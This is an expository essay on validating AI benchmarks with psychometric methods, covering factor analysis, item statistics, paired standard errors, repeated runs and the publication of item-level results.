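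Two benchmarks can measure different skills and still correlate strongly if models vary widely in general ability. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 12 points across a mixed group of models, and scores on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark each also depend on their own independent skill with a standard deviation of 3 points. The two benchmarks then correlate at 144 / (144 + 9), or 0.94, and look interchangeable. Among leading models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 2 points. If the separate skills still vary as much, the correlation falls to 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31.

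Desai and colleagues tested a mixed sample of models, ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Their result shows that the two labels make little difference when ranking such a mixture, but not that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in two models of similar strength. They suggest subtracting the general component from every benchmark and repeating the comparison. Their findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024, but both groups could contain the same mixture of weak and strong models.

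Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible factor structures using the answers of more than 4,000 models to six benchmarks. A structure with a general ability and one further factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general ability alone (AUC 0.95 against 0.90). This suggests that the benchmarks measure more than one ability, but a factor specific to one benchmark could reflect its subject, its format or both. Answers to some questions also remained correlated under all six structures, which violates an assumption of the usual statistical models of ability.

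### Equal totals, different strengths

If models have separate strengths, two of them can reach the same total by succeeding on different questions. The Rasch model can't represent this, because it gives two models of equal ability the same chance on every question. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used an extension that places models and questions on a two-dimensional map:

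log odds of a right answer = ability of the model + easiness of the question − distance between them.

Two models with the same ability can have different chances of answering the same question correctly. If both have an ability of 1 and the question has an easiness of 0.5, the model that is 0.5 away from the question on the map has log odds of 1 and a 73% chance of a right answer, while the model that is 2.5 away has log odds of −1 and a 27% chance. The fitting procedure uses only right and wrong answers, and it puts a question close to the models that do better on it than their overall ability would predict.

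Luo and colleagues fitted the map to the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A variant of the small model Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 questions correctly, and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters answered 3,239 correctly. Their totals differ by 14, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two models was right.

That count alone doesn't prove that the models have different strengths. Two models that each had a 56% chance of answering any question correctly would disagree on 49% of the questions through luck, and these two disagreed on 37%. The results by task are much better evidence. On 250 questions about the order of adjectives, the Phi model scored 92.0% and the DeepSeek model 56.0%. On 250 about geometric shapes, Phi scored 21.6% and DeepSeek 55.6%. Luck can't plausibly explain gaps of 34 to 36 points on that many questions.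 In a separate sample of 100 models, adding the map also improved predictions of held-back answers, even after Luo and colleagues allowed for differences between tasks and between correct answers.

Some apparent special strengths have nothing to do with reasoning. On the map, questions with the same correct answer often lay close together. One task asks whether a person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth. A model called BgGPT correctly answered all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. A model that always gave the same answer would produce one of these patterns, and its overall score of about 50% would not reveal the cause.

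Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost depending on which answer was correct, and removed that amount from its score. The Phi model fell from rank 396 to 814, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344 to 97. These can't be treated as the true ranks because they depend on how the adjustment is made. When Luo and colleagues let the effect of an answer differ between tasks, the adjusted ranks were 615 and 229. They also made a similar adjustment in an experiment that ranked the same models in two ways, by option letters and by the text of the options. The adjustment lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88.

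The map is most useful for finding differences that an overall score hides. Someone still has to read the questions to learn what a group has in common, and someone choosing a model for a particular job can often learn as much from its accuracy on the relevant tasks. The models in this study come from an older public leaderboard, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

### Borrowing the methods or borrowing the tests

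Researchers disagree about whether methods from human testing belong in AI evaluation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that they do. People who use a model care whether it can do mathematics, and a benchmark matters to them only as a sign of that ability. Psychologists have long used noisy questions to estimate things they can't observe, and their statistical models can test assumptions that a plain average hides. Combining many imperfect mathematics benchmarks should also give a better estimate than using any one of them.

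Combining benchmarks doesn't remove errors they share, however, such as those from a common format or a faulty harness. The thesis also notes that human testing has no equivalent of an AI model's size, so the factors that a standard analysis finds may largely reflect size. It therefore proposes a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. This model predicted scores on unseen tasks with an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method from computer science, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64).

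In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) object mainly to reading a model's result on a human test as a measure of a human trait. The test's developers established what its scores mean for people, which doesn't justify assuming measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same trait in the same way in language models. The Potemkin argument leads to a similar conclusion about exams.

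Their best example is a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. Such questionnaires reverse the scoring of some questions, so agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 points on the first kind and 2 on the second, so its average is 3 if the two kinds are equally common. Human averages in one reference sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66, so this model would appear to have a normal human personality even though its answers didn't depend on what the questions asked.

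Sühr and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons between models. MMLU contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If training raises a model's accuracy in law by 10 points, its total score rises by 1.3 points, while the same improvement in chemistry adds 0.2. Law therefore counts about six times as much as chemistry, and nobody has given a reason why it should when the total is meant to measure general intelligence.

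A defender of borrowed methods can accept nearly all of this, because measurement invariance itself comes from psychometrics. The objection is to applying a human test and its interpretation to a new population without first making psychometric checks. Sühr and colleagues recommend factor analysis for building new tests, and they grant that comparing models with people on a human test can be informative. Someone who wants to know whether a model can pass a law exam has to give it the exam. Sühr and colleagues worry about people then trusting the model with legal work, and mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented.

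Designing tests for AI doesn't avoid the hardest problems either. The designers would still have to decide whether an examinee is a model or a model with particular instructions, which models form a representative sample, and how a test can stay valid when the population changes every few months. Sühr and colleagues list all of these as open questions. It is also unclear which traits the new tests should measure. They suggest looking for ways models actually differ in behaviour, and expect that some human traits, such as anxiety, may mean nothing for a model.

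### Judging a benchmark by what it predicts

Another answer is to judge a benchmark only by what it predicts, without asking what it measures. Sühr and colleagues discuss a version of this view from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which benchmarks drive progress because they rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. On this view, researchers can tell which of two methods works better without a theory of intelligence.

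Sühr and colleagues agree that this is valuable, but reply that rankings have proved stable only among models with the same training data. Competing language models don't meet that condition. If one developer trained its model on thousands of exam questions and another didn't, the two models could rank differently on an exam than on other work. This limits what we can conclude about language models from stable rankings on image benchmarks, though it doesn't show that language models' rankings are unstable.

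Evidence about structure can also conflict with evidence from prediction. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied 96 model configurations with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Four were economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. Zhu fixed the criteria in advance and tested whether the economic benchmarks had a factor of their own after adjusting for each model's release date. They did not, which suggests that they measure nothing separate from the other benchmarks.

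Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. With the linear methods that predicted best, using three factors instead of a single general factor lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1, so the improvement is small, but it is probably real. With methods based on decision trees, the single factor did better.

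The two results are compatible, because the three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks. The 12 benchmarks contain more information than a single number can represent, but the economic ones don't share a distinct part of that information. Hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test, because when Zhu hid one, the other three were still among the predictors.

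Predicting scores on another benchmark is also much easier than predicting useful work, since the two benchmarks' scores may depend on the same harness or format. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the strongest factor. Almost any benchmark on which newer models do better will therefore predict almost any other. A prediction counts in a benchmark's favor only if it is about something other than benchmark scores and is more accurate than a prediction based on release date and a general score.

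The FCI has some evidence of that kind. Hestenes and Halloun reported that in an honours physics course, all the students who started below 60% on the inventory had difficulty, while those who started above 60% did not. They thought the FCI and a simple mathematics test were together probably the best available predictor of success in introductory physics. But they advised against using the FCI to decide who may take an introductory course. They believed that low scorers did badly because the courses failed to teach them, and that better teaching would make the score a worse predictor. A benchmark score could likewise become a worse predictor of how well a model does useful work if developers improved the model's weakest skills at that work while its score stayed the same.

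## What should a benchmark pass before laboratories are compared on it?

Physics education researchers check a test in a particular order, because a later check means little if an earlier one has failed. A high reliability coefficient doesn't make up for wrong answer keys. The American standards for educational and psychological testing follow a similar order, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026). Developers have people review the questions, try them on a representative sample and analyse the answers before anyone relies on the scores. Once the test is in use, they keep monitoring the question statistics, since a shift can be a sign that a question has leaked.

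Official guidance for AI evaluators is recent and incomplete. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft of voluntary practices, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Under the draft, evaluators should document what they want to measure, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark's scope, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). Nine countries and the European Union followed in July with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks, and it doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results.

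The table adapts the physicists' checks to models. The last column shows which requirements researchers or official bodies already set and which are inferred from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Step | Unchanged from physics | Changed for models | Agreed threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the score is for | Name the decision and the examinees | Specify each model's settings | None | Testing standards, NIST, International Network |
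| 2. Review the questions | Experts check the wording and the key | Controlled changes to a question replace interviews | None | Review: testing standards. Replacing interviews: inference |
| 3. Pilot the questions | Try them before using the scores | Include models as strong as those to be compared | None; one proposal is 60 to 80 models from ten organisations | Pilot: testing standards. Matching strength: inference |
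| 4. Inspect question statistics | Same formulas | Recompute them among strong models | Only the physicists' cutoffs | Formulas: Jiang and colleagues. Recomputing: inference |
| 5. Estimate the error | Standard error in points | Use models of similar strength and compare them question by question | None for the error; 0.8 for reliability, from human testing | Paired comparison: Wang. Similar strength: inference |
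| 6. Repeat the runs | Same examinee, same questions | Start each run afresh, and vary the prompt too | None | Repeats: International Network. Varying the prompt: inference |
| 7. Repeat at a second site | New examinees elsewhere | Test the same models again as well | None | New examinees: physicists. Same models: inference |
| 8. Publish | Question statistics and reliability | Every answer, with the settings | None | Jiang and colleagues |

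### Purpose and review

Developers use test results to make different decisions, such as whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety training should cover (Anthropic, *Building strong safety evaluations*, 2026). The purpose also determines which errors matter. A NIST publication, announced in the agency's *New Report* in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on exactly the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, measured across the wider population of similar questions. A hospital that has listed every drug combination a model must recognise needs to know the model's benchmark accuracy, while a laboratory that claims its model answers medical questions better than a rival's needs to compare their generalized accuracy.

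The second kind of claim has a larger standard error. In the earlier 198-question example, the standard error for a single run was 2.9 points for the second kind and 1.6 for the first. NIST points out that a difference between two models can therefore be significant for the first kind of claim but not for the second.

The laboratory should also decide in advance the smallest gap it needs to detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using the smallest change that would alter the decision, "not the difference you hope to report".

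Expert review can be applied to AI benchmarks almost as it is in physics. The International Network recommends inspecting the questions by hand where possible. In a stricter version, similar to the physicists' trials with graduate students, experts would answer the questions without seeing the key and then discuss every mismatch. Interviews don't transfer to models, but changing one detail of a question and asking again serves a similar purpose, as changing "comoving" to "attached" did for GPT-5.2. There is no agreed limit on how many faulty questions a benchmark may contain. The limit should depend on the size of the score gap between laboratories. On a 198-question benchmark, a 3-point gap is about six questions, so six wrong keys could be enough to create it.

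### Piloting on models

A benchmark should be piloted, because the opinions of question writers are no substitute for a trial. Question writers for GPQA Diamond labelled each question by level, from hard undergraduate to expert. NIST estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of 22 models and found only a weak relationship between these estimates and the labels. The median difficulty was nearly the same at every level.

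Expert review doesn't guarantee that questions will have good statistics either. The developers of MMLU-Pro wanted a harder and less noisy test than MMLU, so they added distractors, chose the questions more carefully and had experts review them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* computed statistics for 1,000 of the questions from the answers of 72 models released after June 2024. Many of the questions were already very easy for these models, and some discriminated poorly, though fewer than in a sample from MMLU.

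The comparison with MMLU is imperfect because the MMLU statistics come from 66 older models. The MMLU-Pro statistics stayed fairly stable when the researchers enlarged the sample to 122 models and left out one developer at a time. That is encouraging for pilots of this size, but it doesn't show how the questions would work among the few strongest models.

The physicists' cutoffs come from experience with students, so a low discrimination index for models is only a reason to reread the question. Jiang and colleagues report an MMLU question whose correlation with the score on the rest of the test was −0.45, which is low enough to warrant review under any cutoff.

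### Keeping only the questions that discriminate

A developer who has these statistics may want to keep only the questions that separate models best. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, tried this with free-text questions that language models graded. In a pilot with 15 systems, selecting questions this way raised the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.6958. The advantage was less clear in the main study, where the selected set had a reliability of 0.70 with 30 questions and one grading model, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.74 for random samples from three existing benchmarks.

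Selecting questions by how well they discriminate between models can also change what a benchmark measures. Suppose a medical benchmark has 80 questions on common conditions and 20 on rare diseases. Model A answers 78 of the common ones and 12 of the rare ones correctly, and model B answers 75 and 14, so A leads by 90 to 89. Nearly all models get the common ones right, so the 25 most discriminating questions might be all 20 on rare diseases and only 5 on common conditions. If A gets 4 of those 5 right and B gets 3, B leads by 17 to 16 on the shortened benchmark, which mostly measures knowledge of rare diseases.

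This could easily happen with MMLU, because the response curves Takayama and Shimizu fitted were far steeper for government and politics than for high school mathematics. A short version chosen by slope alone would lose most of its mathematics questions. A developer can avoid this by deciding how many questions each topic should have, then choosing the most discriminating ones within each topic. Some questions should stay regardless of their statistics, like those McKagan and colleagues kept in the quantum survey because the topics mattered to lecturers.

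### Settings, repeated runs and a second site

The error estimate has to come from models of similar strength, because a reliability coefficient from a mixed group is too high. The models' settings also have to be final before the comparison. According to the International Network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes is adjusting a model's settings on the same questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the final test.

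That would make scores on a short benchmark less precise. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, and a test of 50 questions has twice the standard error of one with 198. The Network adds that the absolute number of questions usually matters more than the percentage. For GPQA Diamond, practice questions from another source would be better.

The Network also recommends running each question several times, as far as the budget allows. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and objects that NIST's draft treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models as agents, running each task five times. Two models can have the same accuracy even though one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. A single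 run can't reveal this difference, which matters because users can work around only the consistent failures.

Two or three runs are usually enough to rank models on multiple-choice questions. More runs help when a model's answers vary a lot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an example of Miller's in which extra answers per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

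Each repeat also has to be a new reply from the model. Anand sent each grading request three times and at first got identical replies in 99.8% of cases, because the software that relayed the requests was returning stored replies. Those repeats would have made it seem that the models almost never varied. Identification numbers on the replies revealed the problem.

For the second site, the International Network describes a partial substitute. Evaluators run the model on a small exploratory set, check that the result is broadly consistent with the developer's published score and investigate any large discrepancy. But the Network's example of such a set has only two to five questions. Suppose a model should score 88% but a faulty set-up has reduced its score to 75%. It would still get at least four out of five questions right 63% of the time. If the set-up had reduced its score to 21%, like the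 one that read the wrong position, it would get that many right less than 1% of the time. The check therefore catches a badly broken set-up but can't confirm a score to within a few points.

An official laboratory with secret questions could serve as the second site. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both pictures and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Others would still need to check a single official site, because a fault in its set-up would affect every score it published.

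### One comparison worked through

Suppose one laboratory reports that its model answered 174 of 198 questions correctly, and another reports 168 for its model. Exactly one of the two models is right on 20 of the questions.

1. The scores are 87.9% and 84.8%, so the gap is 6/198, or 3.0 points.
2. The first model must be right on 13 of the 20 questions and the second on 7, since 13 + 7 = 20 and 13 − 7 = 6. Both models are right on 161 of the other questions and wrong on 17. Those 178 questions contain no information about which model is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains.
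3. Score each question as 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right and 0 otherwise. The average is 6/198, or 0.030, and the average square is 20/198, or 0.101. The variance is 0.101 − 0.030², or 0.100.
4. The paired standard error is √(0.100 / 198), or 0.022, which is about 2.2 points.
5. The 95% interval for the gap is 3.0 ± 1.96 × 2.2, or from about −1.4 to 7.4 points.

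An analyst who ignored the pairing would combine separate standard errors of 2.3 and 2.5 points into √(2.3² + 2.5²), or 3.4 points. Pairing reduces the standard error without additional testing, and Wang recommends it for comparisons in general. Even so, the gap isn't significant, because 20 tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about 26% of the time.

This calculation treats the laboratories' settings as harmless. If each laboratory's settings add an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error becomes

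√(2.2² + 1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.1 points,

and the interval widens to about −3.0 to 9.1. The 1.5 points are an assumption, but a plausible one. When Xue and colleagues tested other groups' models, their scores typically differed from the published ones by about 2 points.

The laboratories can say that the first model answered six more of these questions correctly in these runs. This is slight evidence that the first model is better at questions of this kind, but the second could still be better.

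Announcing that the models are equally good would be just as wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out a rule that a claim of equal performance needs enough questions to rule out a difference of more than 2 points. Even if the models really are equal, a benchmark needs about 2,200 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out that difference when the models disagree on 10% of questions.

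The same numbers show what the benchmark could have detected. The smallest true gap that would reach significance 80% of the time is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.101 / 198) ≈ 6.3 points.

Detecting a 3-point gap would take roughly 900 questions, not counting the error from the laboratories' settings. More questions don't reduce that error, and with it included, no number of questions could bring the smallest detectable gap below 5.9 points. Before anyone writes more questions, one laboratory should therefore test both models, which removes the part of the error that affects both equally.

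The next step is to review the questions that could affect the gap. These are the 20 on which only one model was marked correct, and any of the 17 both missed on which they chose different options. On the rest, both models chose the same option, so correcting the key would change both scores equally. Reviewers would have to read at most 37 questions instead of 198, and they shouldn't know which model gave which answer. If four of the first model's 13 wins had wrong keys, and the second model had chosen the correct option each time, the second model would lead by two questions.

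### What developers and researchers report now

Some benchmark makers already do this arithmetic. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in 12 languages, has 322 questions in its main test set. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the questions on average. Under a stricter standard of significance than the one above, the smallest gap it can detect among them is therefore 3.6 points, but the largest actual gap is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 questions, on which even a 30-point gap could go undetected, so *PolyRoute* doesn't rank the systems by language.

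*Measuring what Matters* showed in its review that statistical comparison of models is still unusual, and made it one of eight recommendations to benchmark makers. Anand examined 628 papers on AI evaluation and found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run the test more than once. Between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty, depending on who coded the papers. Anand studied tests that language models grade, so these percentages may not hold for multiple-choice tests.

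HELM and some other public leaderboards release part of their results question by question, in differing formats. Outside researchers could compute the MMLU-Pro statistics above because such records were available.

### The case for publishing every answer

Nobody could do the worked comparison from the two published percentages alone, because it also requires the number of questions on which the models disagree. Models scoring 174 and 168 could disagree on as few as 6 questions or as many as 54. The paired standard error would be 1.2 points with 6 disagreements and 3.7 with 54, so the same 3-point gap would be significant in the first case and well within the noise in the second.

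*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should routinely publish the results for every question. Every run already produces these results, but evaluators usually discard them after computing the average. The researchers have released the OpenEval archive in a common format, along with a program that checks whether new data fit the format. They are also developing a program that converts results from different harnesses.

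In one of their own analyses, the researchers used such data to study bAbI Task 15, a set of questions that tests simple deduction. For example, a model must work out which animal Emily is afraid of, given that Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. The researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right. All 240 questions in one group had "sheep" as the answer, and 326 of the 329 in another had "wolf". The models apparently differed partly in which animal they tended to name, which an average score would have hidden.

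Publishing everything conflicts with keeping questions secret. The paper argues that developers can filter known questions out of their training data and that outsiders can use the published answers to investigate contamination. This is only partly convincing, because filtering depends on the developer's willingness and often misses reworded questions. The paper's other suggestions are more practical: holding some questions back, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing after a fixed delay.

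Evaluators can also publish the models' answers without the questions. A response matrix with numbered questions and no text would let anyone compute item difficulty, discrimination, KR-20 and the paired standard error, and it would reveal nothing that a model could memorise. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* asks whether an outsider could run a paired comparison from the published results, and the matrix would pass that test. Publishing written replies is riskier, because a model often repeats the question while reasoning. The matrix wouldn't show why a question has odd statistics, so a few independent reviewers would need confidential access to the question text.

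Current guidance doesn't go this far. The International Network wants evaluators to keep full records, including the model version, provider and all settings, but doesn't require them to publish the records. According to the Princeton researchers, NIST's draft recommends that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results".

### Is there enough money and time?

Testing models on large benchmarks can be expensive. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, describe evaluations with hundreds of thousands of questions, which may take a model days or weeks to answer. They added adaptive testing to HELM to reduce the number of questions. However, adaptive testing makes close comparisons harder because it gives two models different questions. The analyst can no longer compare the models question by question and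 loses the precision gained from pairing.

Short multiple-choice benchmarks are much cheaper to validate. Running 60 models three times on 198 questions produces 35,640 answers, while running ten models once on MMLU produces 140,420. The paired standard error can be calculated from existing answers at no extra cost, and a reviewer can read 37 questions in a day or two. Expert time is the larger expense, since Adams and Wieman estimate that developing one physics test takes about six months of work. The International Network acknowledges that it is still unclear what evaluators with little money should do first. It makes sense to start with the free and cheap checks, because any of them can show that a more expensive one would be wasted.

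A more serious objection is that validation takes too long. A physics test usually takes one or two years to develop, while companies may replace a model within months. By the time a benchmark had passed every step, the strongest models might answer nearly all of its questions correctly.

One option is to require more checks for smaller gaps. A 20-point gap on 198 questions would be convincing even with a standard error of 3.1 points, so a laboratory could report it once reviewers had read the questions and someone had checked the harness. A 3-point gap needs all eight steps. If the models change too quickly to complete them, the laboratory can still publish the scores, but it shouldn't rank the models.

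Developers can also replace questions continuously instead of validating a fixed set once. Each run would include some new questions that don't count towards the score. Those with good statistics would count in later runs, while questions that had become too easy would be dropped. The questions that two versions share would link their scores, putting them on the same scale. However, new questions would be exposed to the companies' systems before they count, and only a few models are strong enough to try out the hardest ones. The link would also fail if the shared questions leaked, because newer models would seem to have improved even if they hadn't.
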